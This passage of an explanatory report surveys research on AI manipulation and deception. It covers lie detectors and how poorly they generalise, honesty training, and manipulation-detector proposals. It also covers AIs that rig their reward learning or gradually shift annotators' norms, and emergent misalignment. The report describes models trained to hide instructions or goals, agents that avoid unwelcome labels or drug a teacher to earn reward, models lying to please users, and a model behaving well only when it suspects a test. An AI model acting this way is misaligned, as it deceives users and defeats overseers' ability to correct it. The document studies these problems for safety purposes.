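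The method was sensitive to distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train the detector and the data it is later used on. When the researchers trained detectors on a different set of lies, the trained models told about as few undetected lies as before, but false alarms increased. For Qwen models, a detector set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. In another test, a detector trained on other models' replies flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful replies at the strictest settings. The shift would be much larger for a manipulation detector trained on film dialogue and used on a chatbot, so designers would do better to label the AI's own conversations.

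How well a lie can be detected may depend on why the model lies as well as what it lies about. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared detectors on models instructed to lie and models that had learned to lie in training, and found that detection could be substantially worse for the second group. It also tested 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, but only with lies told on instruction. It is still unknown whether the good results for larger models extend to lies learned in training. The experiments also did not involve training any model against the detectors.

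All these studies concern false statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied only lies that someone could spot from the conversation itself, and every pair of replies in their data contained one truth and one lie. An AI sales assistant that gives the true number of burglaries but leaves out that they happened thirty years ago would count as honest by this standard.

### Training on examples of honest behaviour

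Labelled interactions can also serve as examples for an AI to imitate, without rewarding it for a low detector score. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried this at the AI company Anthropic. They assembled five situations in which versions of its Claude models gave answers they seemed to know were false. In one, the researchers had trained a model to follow a secret instruction and deny that the instruction existed. In another, an ordinary Claude model gave wrong answers when a user seemed to want the information for something harmful.

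The team chose not to use labelled examples from any of the five situations, because honesty matters most where people cannot check the answers. Instead, it trained the models on other conversations in which the AI was honest despite instructions that encouraged dishonesty. The AI either admitted that it had deceptive instructions or owned up to an earlier lie. For example, an AI car mechanic told to play down safety problems admitted that its reassurance about a grinding brake had been false.

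This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it further, to 65%. Some of the models had learned to lie through earlier training, which almost any new training might have undone. To test this possibility, the team trained the models on unrelated material such as computer code, which helped much less. The results were weakest for a model with a hidden goal, whose honesty rate reached only 36% with honesty training alone, though it is unclear how much information that model had about its own goal.

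Detecting the lies proved harder. The team measured the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking a model whether its own statements were true scored 0.82, and asking a model that had gone through honesty training scored 0.88. Cundy and Gleave's detector scored 0.993 on the same measure, but it had learned from labelled examples of the kind of lie it had to detect, which probably explains part of the gap.

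These results suggest that a designer with labelled records of fair and manipulative dealings should train the AI to imitate the fair ones before using a detector. The model would then start from more honest behaviour, and Cundy and Gleave's penalty for drifting could help preserve it. But a model that imitates people will also copy their lapses, and an honesty rate of 65% still leaves many lies. The Anthropic team says more research is needed to show whether such methods are strong enough for practical use.

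### Finding the detector's mistakes in advance

A designer could also look for manipulation that the detector misses before an AI in training finds it. Tom Davidson proposed a way to do this in May 2023. Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, would use three kinds of AI:

1. A persuader tries to convince people of statements that the researchers already know to be true or false. It may manipulate them if that works, so it runs in a secure environment.
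2. An analyser studies the conversations and describes the methods of persuasion in terms that people can understand and check.
3. Detectors learn to recognise those methods in new conversations.

The detectors could then warn people during conversations with other AIs or affect those AIs' rewards in training. Davidson would repeat the process with each new generation of AI. The developer would release a version never trained to manipulate people, together with detectors already trained on the new manipulation methods. In the sales example, the persuader would ideally find the reply that the detector rated 0.2, and the detector would learn to give it a higher score.

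The known statements can also be used to test persuasion without relying on anyone's opinion of it. Davidson calls a method symmetric if it persuades people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. Suppose one method convinces 60% of people when the statement is true and 58% when it is false, while another convinces 70% and 20%. If half of all statements are true, 51% of the beliefs people form through the first method will be true, compared with 78% for the second. Training could give an AI a higher reward for using the second method.

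This test measures whether people end up believing true things, which is only part of what makes influence fair. A clear voice and a vivid example may help falsehoods as much as truths, but few people would call them manipulative. The test also needs statements whose truth is settled. Wei Dai, who commented on the proposal, asked whether it would work for philosophical questions, where there is no list of such statements.

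Davidson listed several other weaknesses. People may be unable to understand some of the methods a very capable AI discovers, and a method that works in one setting may not show up in tests of another. Experiments on people are slow. An AI could also influence opinion by what it leaves out, which would be hard to detect by examining individual replies. He thought the approach could bring fairly large benefits or very small ones, and wanted experiments to find out.

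Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that success would be dangerous. If the research found methods that work reliably on most people and take no superhuman intelligence to use, criminals, advertisers and autocrats could use them too. Teaching the public to resist the methods might mean revealing them, and people would remain exposed until everyone had the training or the protective software. He compared the project to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and suggested that it might be best to destroy the findings. Davidson had also named leaks as a risk, and his plan would keep the findings from every released AI except the detectors. But a public detector could help a manipulator, who could rewrite a message until the detector no longer flagged it.

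Dearnaley also gave a reason to think the danger might be smaller. People have been deceiving one another for as long as they have had complex language, so evolution has probably given them some resistance to any trick another person could think of. The most effective new methods might then be ones that only a superhuman AI could carry out. That would stop an unaided swindler from using them, but not a swindler with access to such an AI.

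## When the AI can change the people who supply the labels

An AI that deals with people every day can change how they judge interactions, and a detector trained on their judgements will reflect that change. People label interactions as fair or manipulative, the AI learns from the labels, and its conduct then affects what people call fair in the next round of labelling. Suppose an AI sales assistant learns that annotators tolerate ten-minute deadlines on offers. It uses them constantly, and shoppers get used to them. The next year's annotators, who are also shoppers, see nothing wrong with a five-minute deadline.

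*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar loop mathematically. In each round, a model produces several samples, users pick the one they prefer, and their picks help train the next model. The users' preferences also drift towards what the model has been producing, so predicting how the model will change requires predicting how those preferences will change.

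Some evidence suggests that software can change many people at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The experiment did not measure what people considered fair, which may be harder to change than a mood.

### Learning a preference that the AI produced

A thought experiment about heroin shows how this can go wrong even if the AI never sets out to change anyone. The AI's goal is to satisfy a woman's preferences, and it can either force heroin on her or leave her alone. It starts out 90% sure that she dislikes heroin, with a probability of 0.45 that she dislikes it strongly and 0.45 that she dislikes it mildly. Strong preferences count for 2 and mild ones for 1. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to her loving heroin, forcing it on her would have an expected value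 of

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15.

Leaving her alone would be worth 1.15, so the AI leaves her alone.

Now suppose that before acting, the AI learns exactly how she would respond. If it forced heroin on her, she would desperately seek more, and if it didn't, she would take moderate care to avoid the drug. The AI assumes that people are rational and that their behaviour shows what they prefer. The only preference that fits both responses is that she strongly prefers heroin if it is forced on her and mildly prefers to avoid it if it isn't. By that standard, forcing heroin on her scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on her.

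Better predictions have made the AI behave worse. By its own standard it has not manipulated her, because it treats her strange two-part preference as a fixed fact that was true all along. Most people would say that the drug overwrote what she wanted, so her craving is not evidence of her earlier preferences. An AI built on that assumption would ignore the craving. But as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the AI cannot learn from watching her which assumption to use.

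Harmless cases can have the same structure. A man who owns no socks may not bother to look for any, but if someone gives him one, he will look for another. Nobody thinks the gift overwrote his preferences. People could supply the missing distinction by labelling the forced injection as wrong and the sock as fine. However, the woman might call the injection a kindness once she is addicted. An AI that treated her labels as evidence of a fixed standard would conclude that she approves of forced injections once she has had one.

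### When the AI can rig what it learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it, and looked for conditions that would stop such an agent from steering its own learning.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion article, illustrates the difference between the two with a coin that determines which of two reward functions an AI should pursue. Before the AI looks at the coin, each reward function is equally likely. Looking will make it certain of one, but favours neither on average. Turning the coin to heads isn't learning, because it favours the reward function that heads selects.

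To state this formally, let *h* be a complete interaction history and π the AI's policy. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the AI gives them after *h*. The learning process is unriggable if

Σₕ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the interaction onwards. In other words, the AI expects to learn the same reward function, on average, whatever it does.

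A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the AI can discover but not alter. Armstrong and colleagues compare the conditions using a child who can ask either parent about her career and will become a banker or a doctor depending on the answer. Banking would earn her a reward of 10 and medicine 1.

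| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from her mother | Chance of "banker" from her father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, but she doesn't know on which career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

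Suppose a child asks one of her parents which career to pursue and follows the answer. If her parents agree, she can only discover their shared opinion. If they answer independently, she cannot make banking a more likely result, but her choice of parent determines her career whenever they disagree. If she already knows both answers, she picks the career she finds easier by asking the parent who will recommend it. An AI that can choose its annotators and predict their answers can choose its labels in the same way.

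Riggable learning can produce odd behaviour. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking her mother, whichever career is right. She will still ask her mother, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 she would get by asking her father. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small simulated grid. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask either. It stayed formally undecided and went for the banker's money, which scored 4.9 by its own uncertain standard but −0.1 by the correct one. An AI that expects unwelcome labels has a similar reason not to collect them.

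An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it ends up with a reward for white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

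Even the stronger condition does not protect people by itself. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI that is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change that reward function, but it still has good reason to give the teacher a drug that makes her smile. Similarly, an AI with the fixed goal of collecting "fair" labels would have a reason to change the labellers. The heroin AI also seems to meet the condition, since it believes it has merely discovered a fact about the woman.

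Another proposed test is to change the AI's initial values and see where people end up. If learning is honest, people's final values should not depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. Suppose the child's rewards were swapped, so that medicine earned her 10 and banking 1. If she knew her parents would disagree, she would now ask her father instead of her mother, and end up a doctor. If they agreed, the swap would make no difference to the answer. This test might miss an AI that makes people go along with anything it suggests, because AIs with very different initial values could all do this.

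### Which version of a person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built the possibility of change into the mathematics. They let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and gave each θ its own reward function. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Its total reward over a series of steps is then

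Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where *s* is the state of the world and *a* the AI's action. The designer has to decide which θ to use at each step.

In the main example, an AI can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by exposing him to them. Bob as he is now never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them. If the AI scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, the first exposure scores -100 and every later one scores +100, so the total from converting him is positive from the third step on. No policy is best by both Bob's current standards and those he would have as a believer.

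Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Preferences used to judge the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Gives the AI a free hand to influence people |
| Those the person started with | Can lock people into their old preferences |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
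| Those at each moment, but the AI must not change how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Those at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and still rewards clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, none of which may fare worse than if the AI did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

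Carroll and colleagues found that every option either risked undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be of much use. Their deliberately simple examples show that each failure can happen, not how often it would. But they also assumed that the AI already knew everyone's preferences and how those preferences would change, so collecting more data about people would not remove the problem. They point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence on Bob look desirable, so the mathematics alone cannot show which of Bob's selves to trust.

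Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express meta-preferences, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the move from one state of mind to another. A label on an interaction can do this by recording whether someone approves of how the AI changed Bob. But the AI might also change the labeller's state of mind.

### Slow changes in norms

Byrnes describes a gradual version of the problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He is trying to design an AI whose motives loosely resemble human ones. It would want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, but that motive alone might lead it to put everyone on heroin drips. He would therefore add a motive to respect people's preferences and follow social norms. He worries that the first motive would eventually override the second, because the AI could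 follow the norms at every stage while gradually shifting them, perhaps unintentionally, towards permitting what it wants.

An example with invented numbers shows how every step could look acceptable. Suppose annotators rate the pressure in sales talks from 0 to 10, and call a talk manipulative if it is more than 2 points above what they are used to. At first they are used to 3, so they accept anything up to 5. An AI that profits from pressure but loses reward for "manipulative" labels will settle at 5. If the level annotators are used to moves a quarter of the way towards what they hear each year, it rises by half a point a year, and the AI can raise the pressure by the same amount. After four years, annotators accept a pressure of 7, although no talk has been labelled "manipulative".

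A desire to avoid manipulating people might not stop an AI from changing the people who supply its labels. Byrnes observes that people who become good at changing what others want usually use the skill fully and think of it as inspiration or charismatic leadership. An AI could likewise shift the norms while labelling its own conduct "helpful counsel". He also considers making an AI too socially clueless to manipulate anyone, but expects that a sufficiently capable one would figure out how.

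Byrnes says he isn't sure the plan would fail, and he makes no claim about language models. The argument also depends on the AI having a lasting goal that the new norms would serve. Without one, norms might still drift, but there would be less reason for them to keep drifting in the same direction.

### Fixing the labels before deployment

The simplest remedy is to collect all the labels before releasing the AI and never update them. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an AI told to maximise the reward function someone wrote inside an envelope an hour ago cannot change that function, but an AI told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. They conclude that a learning process that people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. Fixing the labels avoids this, but designers then have to get a great deal right in advance,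 including the exact meaning of words such as "asking".

Old labels also preserve any mistakes in them. If designers had recorded Bob's preferences after he became a believer, an AI following them would keep him a believer and convert him again if he recovered. Retraining on fresh labels might not help, because by then Bob would ask to remain a believer.

An AI that serves a person's original wishes may even change that person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable it made him.

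Permanent labels could also block legitimate changes in values. A society that arbitrarily kept people from pursuits that might change them, such as Daniel's weeks of listening to jazz, would limit their freedom to shape their own lives. People have also often been wrong about morality, which is a reason to protect their ability to change their minds. If today's annotators label a hidden pension default as fair, and people later decide after long, open debate that it is manipulative, an AI with permanent labels would still treat it as fair.

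The AI might also make such a debate less likely. When people turn a value into an explicit measure, they tend to stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A manager who reads job applications herself may find an unusual candidate and realise that the firm needs something she hadn't thought of. An AI that screens applications by the firm's existing criteria will discard that candidate, and the manager will never find out. If an AI screened sales talks using a fixed set of labels, people would likewise see fewer of the borderline cases that might lead them to reconsider the labels.

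*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about personal assistants that adapt to their users' past preferences. If many people used them, the assistants could anchor users to values that are becoming obsolete, and so slow the development of values across society.

One objection is that people's deepest values should not change, and that apparent changes in values are usually changes in views about how to serve the same values. Designers could then hold only the deepest values fixed and let everything else develop. But people cannot easily tell which of their values are deepest, and the pension example suggests that even standards of fair influence, which seem a natural choice to hold fixed, can improve.

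### Judging an influence in advance

Designers could keep collecting labels but ask people to judge each influence before it happens, as Byrnes recommends. They would then use the woman's view of heroin from before the injection and disregard her later craving. Ordinary training from human feedback is closer to the opposite, since people compare replies after reading them. Carroll and colleagues note that a model may then learn to win approval through flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out.

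But earlier judgements are not always better. In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Her earlier instruction seems the better guide if the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health, but overruling her is harder to justify if she has recovered or simply reconsidered.

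Slow drift is a more serious problem, because each year's annotators have already changed. In the sales example, each year's annotators would accept the next year's level of pressure if asked about it in advance. Only the original annotators would object to a pressure of 7, and giving them the final say would mean fixing the labels in place.

Kanwal and Tran instead propose allowing some change but limiting it. Like Harms's penalty, their scheme compares people's likely preferences with a baseline, but it caps the gap, both at each moment and summed over time. Suppose that without the AI, people would have stayed used to a pressure of 3. The gap after each of the four years is then 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, a total of 5. A cap of 1.5 on the gap, or of 4 on the sum, would stop the drift in the fourth year. Kanwal and Tran would also ask people afterwards whether they endorse the outcome. People's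 endorsement would be of little use alone, but it means more when the caps limit how much the AI can change them.

How much the cap restricts an AI depends on the baseline used to measure its influence. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They concede that a baseline without intervention works badly where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, a limit strict enough to stop the sales assistant might also stop an AI from helping someone give up heroin.

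### Labellers the AI never meets

In a third version of Armstrong and colleagues' envelope, the AI must maximise the reward that people would have written if the AI had never been turned on. The AI cannot influence that reward, but somebody still has to work out what it is. Labels from people who have never dealt with the AI could be used to estimate it. Unlike fixed labels, these could be updated as those people's views developed.

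Once an AI system is in wide use, it is hard to find annotators it hasn't influenced. Someone who never talks to an AI sales assistant still shops alongside people who do, and may pick up their tolerance for pressure. Annotators are also exposed to the AI through the transcripts they read, and a transcript that persuaded the customer may persuade them too. The more isolated annotators are, the less they may know about the people whose dealings they judge.

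Separating people from the AI temporarily is more practical. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which researchers randomly assigned some people to stop using Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those people became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A developer could likewise pay a random group of users to avoid its AI for some months, then compare their labels with other users' labels. A difference would suggest that the AI had changed what people call fair. But if the AI had already changed the norms of the whole society, both groups might give the same labels.

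The comparison would still be useful, because labels can change for other reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked members of the public to decide who should receive a kidney in hypothetical cases, and found that some people's preferences shifted within days. Their choices alone did not show why. The study recommends asking people for their reasons, which could help separate a considered change of mind from random variation. Reasons are less helpful for detecting an AI's influence, because an AI that changes someone's mind will often have supplied the reasons too.

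## Extending the labels to abstract choices

Governments may one day ask AIs for advice on questions that look nothing like a sales talk, such as whether to encourage people to have more children. The answer to that question depends partly on how many people should exist. If the AI works out an answer alone, it has nobody to deceive. The people whose existence is at stake cannot accept or reject an offer, so there is no familiar interaction to label.

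If the AI discusses with an official how many people should exist, annotators can label the conversation, but they lack the usual grounds for judging it. In the burglar alarm example, they could check the seller's figures, and most would agree that a ten-minute deadline is a poor reason to buy. They can't look up how many people should exist, and philosophers disagree about which arguments on the subject are good.

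One such argument, from Derek Parfit, starts with a population in which everyone is very happy. Adding some less happy people, whose lives are still worth living, harms nobody, so the result seems no worse. Evening out everyone's welfare at a level slightly above the new average then seems an improvement. Repeating these steps eventually leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which, by this reasoning, is better than the original one. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant. Some philosophers accept it, and others reject one of the steps.

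Salespeople use a pattern similar to Parfit's argument when they ask for a series of small agreements, until the customer accepts something she would have refused at the start. A detector trained on sales talks might therefore flag the argument as manipulative, although philosophers present it to one another openly and can inspect every step.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose annotators have labelled thousands of scams as manipulative and thousands of pieces of open, sound advice as fair. Every label fits the rule that hidden influence is wrong, but also the rule that influence against a person's interests is wrong. The table applies both rules to the labelled cases and two new ones.

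| Case | "Hidden influence is wrong" | "Influence against a person's interests is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| A seller invents burglaries to sell an alarm | Wrong | Wrong |
| A friend openly gives sound advice | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A hidden pension default leaves workers better off | Wrong | Acceptable |
| An open moral argument persuades a woman to give her retirement savings to a cause that helps future generations | Acceptable | Depends on which interests count |

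In the last case, the argument changes what the woman thinks her interests are. She had planned a comfortable retirement, and now she thinks that people born two centuries from now matter as much as she does. The argument worked against her interests as she saw them before, but it served them as she sees them now. The second rule can't be applied until somebody chooses between the two views.

Further labels on scams and good advice would not help an AI choose between the rules. By Bayes' theorem, its odds after seeing the labels are

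P(rule 1 | labels) / P(rule 2 | labels) = [P(labels | rule 1) / P(labels | rule 2)] × [P(rule 1) / P(rule 2)].

Both rules predict these labels equally well, so the fraction in the first brackets is 1, and the odds don't change even after a million labels. A single label on the pension default could change the odds a great deal. If annotators follow the correct rule 90% of the time, a "manipulative" label is nine times as likely under the first rule as under the second, so even odds become nine to one.

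Without such labels, the result depends on the starting odds, which in a neural network come from what the model learned earlier and how the training works. Researchers don't set these odds directly, so they have to find out by experiment which rule a model will follow in new cases. Even the right rule would only govern how an AI may discuss population with people, not settle how many people should exist.

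### Whether methods from factual questions work in philosophy

In a comment on Davidson's manipulation detectors, Wei Dai raised the related problem that people have neither a list of settled philosophical truths nor a clear understanding of which philosophical arguments are good and which are manipulative. Dai worried that some deceptive tactics might work only on philosophical topics. Training on other topics would not reveal these tactics, and nobody could train directly on philosophy without such a list.

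Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, shared the concern but thought that proposals like Davidson's looked promising. Otherwise, he argued, developers would teach AIs to imitate human reasoning. An AI could write what people would write, only faster, or produce arguments that people would find good. It could also predict what people would think after longer reflection, but he thought this would at best speed up their thinking. He argued that one of the few plausible ways to do better is to find ways of reasoning that work on questions where the world provides feedback, and then use them on questions where it doesn't. Davidson's detectors would do this for one skill, recognising how an argument can mislead.

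Finnveden added that all human ability in philosophy arguably comes from this kind of transfer. Evolution selected human genes for practical success, and this made people much better at philosophy than their ape ancestors.

Dai accepted that such methods could help, but he found it plausible that philosophical reasoning partly differs in kind from empirical reasoning. If so, methods developed on empirical questions would miss something important. He also doubted whether machine learning can pick up everything that matters by imitating people.

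The two positions are compatible, because some tricks are the same on any subject. A detector trained on factual disputes could plausibly identify when someone misquotes an opponent or changes the meaning of a word halfway through an argument about population. It would be less useful on Parfit's argument, where people disagree about how much weight to give the strong feeling that the conclusion is wrong. Factual disputes offer little practice at this, because people can usually rely on a measurement instead of a feeling. Finnveden's evolutionary example gives reason to expect some transfer, but it doesn't show how reliable the transfer is, because people can measure their philosophical progress only with their own philosophical judgement. Davidson's approach might therefore remove some bad arguments without showing which of the remaining ones are good.

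### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

Loconte and colleagues found that detectors trained on lies about memories and plans failed on lies about opinions. Detectors that read a language model's activations have done better, though unevenly. Cundy (2025) says in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that they transfer well across datasets "to some extent".

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A detector trained on any one of these subjects did well on the other four, which is encouraging for extending detectors from facts to values. However, the ethical statements described conduct widely recognised as right or wrong, such as telling a jury the truth. A detector could do well on them by tracking convention, which wouldn't help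 with Parfit's argument because there is no convention about it.

The same detectors did barely better than guessing when the model lied to please its user. In these cases, a user who claimed expertise had favoured a different answer to a science question, and the model had dropped its own. A model could easily do the same in a moral discussion. Ying and colleagues also trained a detector on every kind of statement and lie together, and it did well on all of them. They recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that the detector may still miss a new kind of deception.

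*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compares three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, lies told while playing a character, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. The table shows how well detectors separated lies from honest answers in the largest model. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
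|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 means the detector usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Kumar also noticed that 29–41% of the "deceptive" answers to factual questions were true, even though the model had been told to lie. The detector scored just as well on these, so it may have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the lie.

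Varied training data solved the easier problem of handling new styles. When the models answered in unusual styles, such as slang or pirate talk, detectors trained only on ordinary answers often failed. Detectors also trained on four of these styles scored about 0.98 on four new ones. This problem is easier because a change of style is a much smaller step than a move from sales talks to population ethics.

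*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) helps to explain the failures. Detectors scored 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 on three unfamiliar sets of deceptive answers. New detectors trained on each set scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87 using only a compressed version of the activations. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the first detectors had learned a pattern from the original labels that did not carry over. A manipulation detector could fail in the same way if it learned to recognise harm when its designers wanted it to recognise concealment.

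*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that lie detectors with access to more of a model's internal layers were not always better at catching unfamiliar types of lie, although making the detectors larger did help. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that detectors of truthful answers generally fail on new tasks.

A lie also requires a belief that the speaker contradicts. *Did you lie?* found only limited evidence that the models in many earlier tests held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. In its own tests of models that reasoned about their hidden beliefs in writing, three of the four detectors were right only 50–65% of the time. A model may have no settled belief about how many people should exist, in which case a lie detector would have nothing to detect.

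### Reward models on unfamiliar subjects

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested how well reward models, which rate answers during training, perform across 69 changes of subject, difficulty or style. In one of the better results, a model trained to judge answers to programming questions picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. It seemed to have learned the general idea of following instructions.

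Clymer and colleagues then wrote cases to distinguish this idea from others that fit the training data equally well. In one set, the instruction mentioned a reward, such as $100, for disobeying it, and the models often preferred the disobedient answer. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour answers that sound like a typical person on the internet. Larger models did better when the subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did no better on the cases designed to expose a wrong rule. The best of several training methods scored close to chance or worse on six of the 15 hardest changes.

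These models are old, but recent work doesn't justify assuming broad generalisation. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes a new way to train a reward model in three specialist areas. The model's accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 59% before the training to 61% after it. On one test of creative writing, it scored 65%, while a model trained on a mixture of the three areas scored 68%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that randomly replacing some words in the answers reduced a reward model's accuracy from 72% to 66%.

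### Narrow examples with broad effects

Training sometimes generalises much further than intended. In 2025, Betley and co-authors found that training a language model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in several fields, but not after training on matching good advice. After training on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the bad behaviour.

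The effect has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 test questions lay from the harmful training examples in the original model's activations. The further away a question was, the less harmful the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the examples in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, roughly halved the effect on average, even though the content stayed the same. If labels on fair dealing behave similarly, they may have only a weak influence on questions far removed from a sales talk, such as those in population ethics.

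Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits improved a model's behaviour in other areas. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to respond well to requests involving either harassment or illegal acts, and it became safer across a much wider range of requests.

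They repeated this with four sets of principles. Three were based on consequences, duties and virtues respectively, and the fourth made the AI subordinate to humans. The training requests were the same each time, but another model had revised the answers to fit each set. Each trained model tended to endorse general statements that matched its principles. For instance, models trained on consequence-based answers about harassment or crime agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about duty.

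Del Pinal and colleagues worked with refusals of harmful requests, but their result suggests a risk for labelled interactions. An AI might learn to weigh consequences if annotators explain that a scam was wrong because the customer lost money, or to follow duties if they explain that it was wrong because the seller lied. These outlooks can lead to different views on population ethics, even though the annotators never meant to express a view on it.

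Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: training strengthens a character that the model had already learned to imitate, the model responds to the intention that the examples imply, or the training process favours broad changes. Until the right explanation is known, designers cannot easily predict how a new set of labels will affect a model.

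None of these experiments trained a model on labels of fair and manipulative dealings and then tested it on disputed moral arguments. The researchers scored models against accepted answers or against standards they had chosen themselves. Their results can show that training on one subject changes a model's behavior on another, but not that the change is an improvement where there is no accepted answer.

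### Adding borderline cases

One response is to add training examples closer to the hard cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen only forks with three to five tines may misclassify one with two or six. Adding such examples should help, but somebody first has to decide whether they count as forks. The post's example for ethics is a future AI that notices humans are only a tiny share of the beings it could help or harm.

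Labels on hidden but helpful nudges would distinguish between the two rules about manipulation, but only because annotators had already made the moral decision. Training would then extend that decision to similar cases. This is a serious limitation for population ethics, since an annotator would need a view on how many people should exist before labelling an answer right or wrong.

One commenter on the post questioned what it would mean to broaden the data "on the relevant dimensions", and suspected that even slightly broader coverage might require vastly more examples. The post's author replied that nobody really knows how to describe these dimensions. For example, a model may represent being honest separately from being honest only when someone could detect a lie, and training for honesty might mainly strengthen the second. Either would fit labels on everyday dealings, where annotators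 can usually find out who lied. But a model that had learned only the second might mislead officials about population ethics, because nobody could catch it.

Unusual examples may also look artificial. Another commenter said that Anthropic had tried similar training with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being tested. The post's author agreed that this was bad news, because the model might behave well only when it suspects a test. More varied examples might help, but the author was unsure how much.

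Even many borderline labels might not reveal the principle behind them. Stuart Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a man in a room with a closed window. The man values keeping it closed at 2 and opening it at 1. If an AI shows him a video about mountain climbing, he thinks about fresh air and values an open window at 4. If it shows him local pollution figures, he becomes irrationally afraid and values a closed window at 3. An AI that maximises his satisfaction will show him the video, and he will be pleased with the result. To recognise this as manipulation, the AI would have to know his meta-preference against having his preferences changed in this way.

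Some researchers hope that an AI could infer the right meta-preferences by observing enough decisions. Armstrong doubts it, because this approach relies entirely on judgements about particular cases. He wants meta-preferences to take priority, especially in situations very different from those people are used to. He would need examples or a proof before trusting an AI to infer them correctly. He concedes that his own alternative is not really defined.

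His doubt also applies to labels, since each label is a judgement about one case. Designers could also ask annotators directly about principles, such as whether hidden influence is wrong even when it helps. A clear answer would separate the two rules without any borderline labels. But someone who condemns all hidden influence in principle may still call the pension default fair, and designers would then have to decide which answer to follow.

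### Labelling the deliberation

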